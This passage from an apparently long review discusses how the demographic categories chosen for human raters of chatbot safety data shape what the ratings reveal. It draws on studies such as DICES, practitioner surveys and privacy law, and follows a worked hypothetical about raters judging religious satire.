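| Education | 58.3 → 60.8 | 57.5 → 56.2 | 58.8 → 56.2 |
| Region | 56.7 → 59.7 | 60.3 → 57.2 | 62.5 → 58.7 |
| All examples | 56.6 → 59.1 | 51.2 → 55.7 | 56.8 → 59.1 |

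The profiles helped most with race, where two of the models had done badly when given only the group's name. For education and region, the same two models did better with the name alone than with the profile. The overall gains of 2 to 5 points also slightly overstate how much values themselves help, because the profiles came from the groups' real answers, which the names alone did not reveal.

The experiment still relied on demographic categories. Each profile averages the values of everyone who shares a label, so it can't represent the members who differ from that average. The scoring also misses them, because if 55% of a group chooses one answer and 45% another, a model gets full marks for naming the first. Sorensen and colleagues had found that a profile of one person helps predict that person's answers, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

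Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) start from individual raters in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. A language model first marks which features from a long list appear in each conversation, such as a false claim presented as true or a chatbot that changes the subject. A simple program then looks for combinations of features that reproduce one rater's verdicts, giving rules of the form "unsafe if this and this are both present". The researchers tested the approach on two artificial raters, one instructed to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe, and the rules correctly showed the difference.

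On DICES, the rules first revealed problems that had little to do with values. Some raters marked conversations unsafe because of what the *user* wrote, although their task was to judge the chatbot. Others objected when the chatbot dodged an offensive remark instead of rejecting it; the instructions apparently didn't say whether that was acceptable. Both patterns would look like strictness in a table of average ratings.

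Oesterling and colleagues then built rules for whole demographic groups. In one conversation, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responds by talking warmly about the wonders of nature. The rule for Millennial raters marked this exchange unsafe, while raters from Generation X and older were more likely to accept it. Raters with college degrees, unlike those with a high school education or less, objected when a chatbot appeared to recommend tea for a cough.

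These group rules are more informative than a gap between two averages because they show what the groups disagree about. They are also fragile, because they come from the majority vote within each group. A group that splits 51 to 49 and another that splits 49 to 51 get opposite verdicts though they hardly differ. Uncertainty was greatest for some of the racial groups, which were small. Oesterling and colleagues say their rules show what raters disagree on but not why.

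They suggest adding each group's distinctive rules to the majority's, so that a reply counts as unsafe if it breaks any group's rules. This would preserve objections that a majority vote discards, such as the one to the lynching joke. It would also let every group listed on the form, but no other group, veto a reply. A group that finds the system too restrictive would gain nothing, because the added rules can only make verdicts stricter.

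### From the category to the model's behaviour

The training and prompting experiments give the firmest evidence that labels matter. Ramesh and colleagues changed how well a model fitted particular groups by using group labels in training, and adding a group name or value profile to a prompt clearly changes the model's answers. But most of these tests had models choose from a fixed list of answers, and Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether leanings measured that way appear in ordinary conversation.

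Kim and colleagues looked at free text. Most models shifted their written replies when asked to hold a value strongly or to reject it, but not for every value, and conformity was among the hardest to shift. Over conversations of 100 turns, two models told at the start to value or reject benevolence gradually drifted back towards neutral.

The claim that the categories on a rater form shape how a finished chatbot behaves is still an inference, because none of these studies trained two models on the same ratings with different sets of categories and then compared their replies. Oesterling and colleagues, for example, did not test whether a safety policy revised with their rules would change a model, and they leave that to future work.

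An experiment that separated Middle Eastern and North African raters from white raters would not change an ordinary reward model's training comparisons or scores, because demographic labels are not used in training. The category can still matter if a team uses it to set a recruitment quota. If 90% of Middle Eastern and North African raters objected to a reply and 30% of everyone else did, raising the group's share of the pool from 1% to 10% would lift the overall objection rate from 30.6% to 36%. Most raters would still accept the reply.

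## Practitioner interviews and design proposals: choosing categories and their costs

*A hunt for the Snark* (Kapania, Taylor and Wang, 2023) reports interviews with 16 AI practitioners and a survey of 44. The practitioners generally believed that raters' backgrounds affect the results and talked about diversity in nuanced ways, but they rarely planned for it when choosing raters. They often had little information about the raters, the work was spread over several teams, and diversity competed with other goals. They also tended to confuse diversity with bias and to treat differences between raters as a flaw to correct. A manager who thinks this way would dismiss the four people who objected to the care-home reply as unreliable raters.

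Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Data Equity*, found a similar gap between belief and practice when they surveyed 47 people who work on language datasets in the United States. While 96% thought the demographic background of the people producing a dataset can affect it, only nine described their own efforts to make their data more diverse, and 28 said this didn't apply to their job or wasn't a considerable factor.

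Five practitioners in a focus group blamed money and deadlines. One said that a company first looks at "how they can produce the most data for the least cost". Another, who had worked as an annotator for about two years, said that speed had mattered much more than quality. That experience may not be typical, since 68% of the survey respondents said they judged annotators by quality and 32% by speed.

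Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers in late 2025, and all ten described choosing between expert, crowdworker and AI annotators as a major decision. Seven said that cost or time kept them from using experts regularly. The decisions that Harvey and colleagues list don't include the annotators' demographic makeup. Most of the researchers also tried to reach high agreement, partly because outsiders expect it as proof of quality. A team under that pressure has little reason to add a question that might reveal disagreement.

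All three samples are small, and people who agree to discuss dataset quality probably care about it more than most. In a similar study, *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), researchers contacted 204 people to get 30 interviews. If even these practitioners seldom plan for rater diversity, their colleagues probably do so even less often. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of datasets in which people judge how good an argument is, likewise finds only five whose makers selected raters for traits such as gender or politics.

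Which raters a team needs depends on what it wants from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension:** raters apply the designers' own judgment to more cases than the designers could handle, so the team should pick people who will reproduce that judgment.
- **Evidence:** raters supply information, such as whether a joke would hurt believers, so the team should pick people in a position to know.
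- **Authority:** raters have a right to a say on the public's behalf, so the pool should represent the public.

A company that only wants raters to apply its rules has little use for demographic categories, except perhaps to find out who misreads the rules. In the other two roles, where raters contribute knowledge or votes, the categories determine whose knowledge or votes the team can identify.

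### Six hundred raters and a joke about religion

Suppose a developer wants to test whether its chatbot handles religious satire acceptably and can pay for 600 American raters. They will judge 100 pieces written by the chatbot, including a comic sketch about Muhammad and a joke about a priest who drops a communion wafer. About 1% of American adults are Muslim, so a nationally proportional pool would include six Muslims. If 80% of Muslims and 25% of everyone else find the sketch unacceptable, the overall objection rate is about 26%. Suppose the wafer joke gets 26% too.

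The team could choose its categories in at least five ways:

| Categories | Best case | Main cost | What the satire test would record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ones | Comparing results with other datasets | Very little, since platforms sell ready-made samples | Age, sex and race | Religion |
| Raters' own words, sorted later | Nobody knows beforehand which distinctions matter | Sorting by hand, and rare answers that identify people | Answers such as "Sunni, not strict" | A reliable figure for Muslims, with only six of them |
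| Chosen for the task after a pilot | The subject clearly affects certain communities | The pilot and special recruitment | Religion, with places reserved for Muslims | Religions without reserved places |
| Values or past ratings | Predicting what each rater will say | Extra questions or ratings for everyone | How much each rater minds jokes about sacred things | Offence to one religion in particular |
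| None | Being identified could endanger raters | Almost nothing | The share of all raters who object | Who objects |

### Keeping the standard categories

A team that records age, sex and race can compare its results with DICES or DIVE and weight them to the census. In the satire test, though, the six Muslims would be spread across several racial groups, because many American Muslims are Black, South Asian or of Middle Eastern descent. If two of the six are among 36 Asian raters, the expected objection rate for Asian raters rises from 25% to 28%, which is well within the margin of error of about 14 points for a group that small. Adding a Middle Eastern or North African category wouldn't solve the problem, since many Arab Americans are Christian.

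*Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares data annotation to experimental psychology, which has long paid little attention to who its participants are. In the 1970s, psychologists began moving experiments onto computers, where they could measure performance on artificial tasks very precisely. They then generalised from mostly Western participants, often students, to all of humanity. Smart and colleagues see a similar assumption in annotation, where companies treat raters as interchangeable units of "human computation" whose judgments anybody could have made.

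In commercial annotation, many raters live in poorer countries and judge material from richer ones. They use labels written by technologists in the richer countries, who rely on "state categories" (the races and genders found on censuses and identity cards) for legal and policy reasons. Smart and colleagues warn that annotation can fix these categories in place while the identities keep changing.

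Smart and colleagues' argument is mainly about the labels raters give to people in images and text, but it applies fairly well to the demographic categories raters choose for themselves, since those often come from the same official lists. Their work is theoretical and offers no new measurements. They also note that reliable figures on annotators are hard to find because companies keep them private.

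One of its authors, the sociologist Ellis Monk, has proposed an alternative to yes-or-no categories. In *Inequality without Groups* (2022), he draws on the psychological finding that people treat category membership as a matter of degree, seeing a robin, for example, as a more typical bird than a penguin. Monk argues that people likewise see some members of a racial group as more typical than others, because of skin tone or other cues, and treat them differently as a result. In earlier work he found that health gaps between lighter- and darker-skinned Black Americans could be as large as those between Black and white Americans. A single box for "Black" hides such gaps, so he proposes that researchers measure the cues and degrees of typicality directly.

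The satire test could apply this idea by asking Muslim raters how often they pray and whether strangers take them for Muslims. Suppose a third of them rarely pray, and 50% of that group object to the sketch, compared with 95% of the rest. The average is still 80%, but it describes neither group well. Getting this detail requires asking several questions instead of one and recruiting far more than six Muslims. Monk's theory is also mainly about how others treat people, and linking that treatment to people's values requires separate evidence.

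### Letting raters describe themselves

Free-text answers like PRISM's suit a team that doesn't yet know which distinctions matter, because the team can later sort the same answers differently. At PRISM's 96% rate of agreement on religion, two people sorting the satire team's 600 answers would disagree on about 24 of them. But free text doesn't add raters, so with six Muslim raters, the margin of error on their 80% would still be more than 30 points.

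*Label from Somewhere* (2026) asked 30 raters recruited through Prolific to reflect on how their background affects their judgments. Their reflections revealed combinations of traits and experiences that a fixed form would miss, but reflecting also led some raters to change their views and could be emotionally demanding. A Muslim who has just written a paragraph about her faith may judge the sketch more harshly or more generously than she otherwise would. The satire team could check for this by asking a random half of the raters to write their reflections after rating instead of before.

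### Choosing categories for the task

Parrish, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-Aware Annotation for Conversational AI Safety*, propose a way to find out which groups matter before paying for a full set of ratings. They tested it in a simulation with existing ratings from the smaller DICES set:

1. The whole pool of 120 raters judges 50 conversations in a pilot.
2. For each type of harm, such as racial or political, the team finds the demographic group that most often answered "unsafe".
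3. Each of the other 300 conversations goes to five raters, at least three of them from the group that was most sensitive to that type of harm. If even one of the five calls the conversation unsafe, the team flags it.

Parrish and colleagues counted a conversation as truly unsafe if at least 10% of the whole pool had called it unsafe. Over 1,000 runs, the method caught an average of 83.0% of the truly unsafe conversations, compared with 79.5% for five raters drawn at random. The share of flagged conversations that were truly unsafe was almost the same, at 96.3% for the method and 96.5% for the random raters. The method used 7,500 ratings, about 18% of the 42,000 needed for every rater to judge every conversation.

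The saving is less impressive compared with the random draw, which needed only 1,500 ratings for the same 300 conversations. The pilot took another 6,000, and the money for all 7,500 would have paid for 25 random raters per conversation instead of five. The pilot makes more sense for a large dataset. It would add only 4% to the cost of rating 30,000 conversations with five raters each.

The standard for "unsafe" was also so broad that it covered 92% of the conversations, so flagging all of them would have caught every unsafe one and been right 92% of the time. Raising the threshold to 15% of the pool reduced that share to 80% and left a similar gain of 3.1 points. The bigger problem is that a group that says "unsafe" more often will catch more unsafe conversations even if it notices nothing that others miss. Parrish and colleagues didn't compare their method with picking strict individuals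 of any background, so we can't tell how much the demographic categories contributed.

The simulation would have been particularly weak on religion. Only 3.6% of the conversations were labeled for religious harm, so a pilot of 50 would contain fewer than two on average. The data included raters' age, race or ethnicity, gender and education, but not their religion, so the method could never have picked Muslims as the group most sensitive to an attack on Islam. It might have picked an age group or a racial group instead, based on one conversation.

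The satire team would face the same problem, because a pilot with 120 raters in national proportions would include about one Muslim. The pilot could confirm that religion matters only if somebody already suspected that it did. Maurer and colleagues suggest analysing existing datasets to decide where to spend an annotation budget. This would be cheaper than a new pilot, but few of those datasets record raters' religion.

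Suppose the team acts on its suspicion and recruits 150 Muslims, 150 Christians, 150 Jews and 150 people with no religion. The margin of error for each group is at most 8 points, so a gap between 80% and 25% would be easy to detect. But the national estimate would be less precise. Christians outnumber Muslims by about 60 to one in the United States, and once the team weights the groups to their real sizes, its 600 raters give an estimate only as precise as one from about 280 randomly chosen raters. The pool would also include no Hindus, Buddhists or Sikhs.

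The most relevant trait may also be an experience rather than an identity. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which people with ties to a Chicago community read images posted by gang-involved young people there very differently from social work students trained for the task. But it's hard to recruit people by experience. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a study that used screening questions to separate people with and without direct experience of a subject. In its scenario about religion, 5 of the 12 people classed as lacking that experience later said they had it, because the screening questions had covered a narrower kind of experience.

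### Recording values or past ratings

Past ratings and value profiles usually predicted individual answers better than demographics did, so the satire team might ask raters for their views on satire instead of their religion. It could ask how strongly they agree that nobody should joke about what others hold sacred, or have each of them rate 20 practice jokes, which would add 12,000 ratings.

Suppose 30% of raters strongly agree with that statement, and 70% of them object to the wafer joke, compared with 7% of the others. The value question then explains the reaction to that joke very well. It would bring together devout Catholics, devout Muslims and perhaps a few atheists who dislike seeing believers mocked, a group that no demographic form would have revealed. (The question comes close to asking for the rating itself, though, so a strong relationship isn't surprising.)

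Grouping raters by their answers to the value question would work less well for the sketch about Muhammad. Some Muslims enjoy jokes about clergy and religious habits but object to jokes about the Prophet. Their answers would place them with the tolerant raters, where their objections would look like noise. A team that recorded both religion and values could see the pattern if it had recruited enough Muslims.

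### Recording no demographics

The team could also ask raters nothing about their demographics. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multicultural benchmark for AI safety, took roughly this approach in Taiwan. It describes its Taiwanese volunteers as diverse in gender and profession but collected no detailed demographics, on the grounds that they were irrelevant to the research aims and would mean storing personal data unnecessarily. As a result, nobody can use the data to check whether the volunteers' backgrounds were irrelevant.

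The worry about personal data is reasonable. Andrus and Villeneuve's *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* describes several risks of collecting demographic data, even for a good cause. Someone may be able to identify people even after their names are removed. An ex-Muslim who approved of the sketch could be in danger if her relatives recognised her from her age, home town and former religion. Governments can demand data that a company collected for another purpose, and a leak can make people more guarded. After users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer of them disclosed it.

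Organisations also find new uses for old data. In 2019 the US government developed a tool to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. A year later, during the pandemic, prison officials began using it to decide who could move to home confinement. A satire team that promised to use raters' religion only for one safety test would have to make sure nobody later used that data to target advertising.

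Andrus and Villeneuve also point out that categories can misrepresent the people in them, and that a company holding the data gets to decide what counts as fair treatment. They discuss technical protections such as k-anonymity, which merges answers until nobody has a unique combination. Putting the ex-Muslim into a larger group protects her but also makes her disagreement harder to see. The DICES analysts faced the same dilemma when they merged four MENA raters into "Other". A trusted outside organisation could instead hold the detailed answers and release only the results, though the figures for very small groups might still identify someone.

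European law makes some categories harder to collect than others. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health or sexual orientation. Organisations may process such data only under specific exceptions. The most obvious one for a rater pool is explicit consent, and another covers research with suitable safeguards. Organisations must tell raters what the data are for, and raters can withdraw their consent.

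Age and gender are not among the GDPR's special categories of personal data, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer them. But they explained almost none of the differences in values in the cross-country studies. Teams that would rather record values can still face the GDPR's restrictions, because a profile that identifies someone as a devout opponent of blasphemy reveals a religious belief. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions, but a chatbot that writes jokes would not normally count as high-risk.

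The main argument for collecting the data anyway is that a team can't check for disparities between groups it hasn't recorded. Andrus and Villeneuve accept this, writing that without group data, companies tend to release a system, learn from individual complaints that it discriminates, and then patch it. They give the example of early COVID-19 records in the United States, which often left out patients' race and so obscured the disease's effects on Black, Indigenous and Latino communities. The "colorblind" proposal for the census would also hide disparities without reducing them.

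In the satire test, both jokes would have the same 26% objection rate, and the data wouldn't show that one of them offended most Muslims. Andrus and Villeneuve suggest small-scale and qualitative research as another way to find such problems. The team could keep its 600 raters anonymous and separately interview 20 Muslims about the sketch, with much less risk to privacy. Twenty interviews would probably be enough to discover the objection and the reasons for it, but not to estimate how many Muslims share it.

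### Writing the choice down

Whichever categories a team picks, readers need to know what it did. CrowdWorkSheets, the documentation form proposed by Díaz and colleagues, has five parts: how the team designed the task, how it selected annotators, which platform it used and what it paid, how it analysed the ratings, and how it will release and maintain the dataset. Among other things, the form asks:

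- whether the team favoured or screened out any perspectives, and how;
- whether it used demographic traits to select annotators;
- whether the communities that a resulting model might affect are represented in the pool;
- whether it looked for patterns in the disagreement;
- how the individual ratings relate to the final labels;
- whether annotators can later withdraw their data.

Díaz and colleagues fill in the form for an imaginary dataset of 20,000 tweets rated for toxicity. The team favours raters who have experienced online harassment. It also considers certain tweets unambiguously toxic and rejects anyone who doesn't mark them as toxic. This rule may keep out trolls, but it would be risky for the satire test. If the team used the sketch about Muhammad as one of its unambiguous examples, it would reject the raters who found the sketch harmless and then report that the rest agreed.

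The form has no field for the exact wording of the demographic questions or for how the team merged the answers. Mickel's documentation sheet for racial categories would fill part of that gap. Both forms would take little effort to complete. If a satire test used only standard categories, an entry such as "We did not ask about religion, and about six of our 600 raters were probably Muslim" would be enough to stop a reader from taking the 26% as evidence about Muslims.
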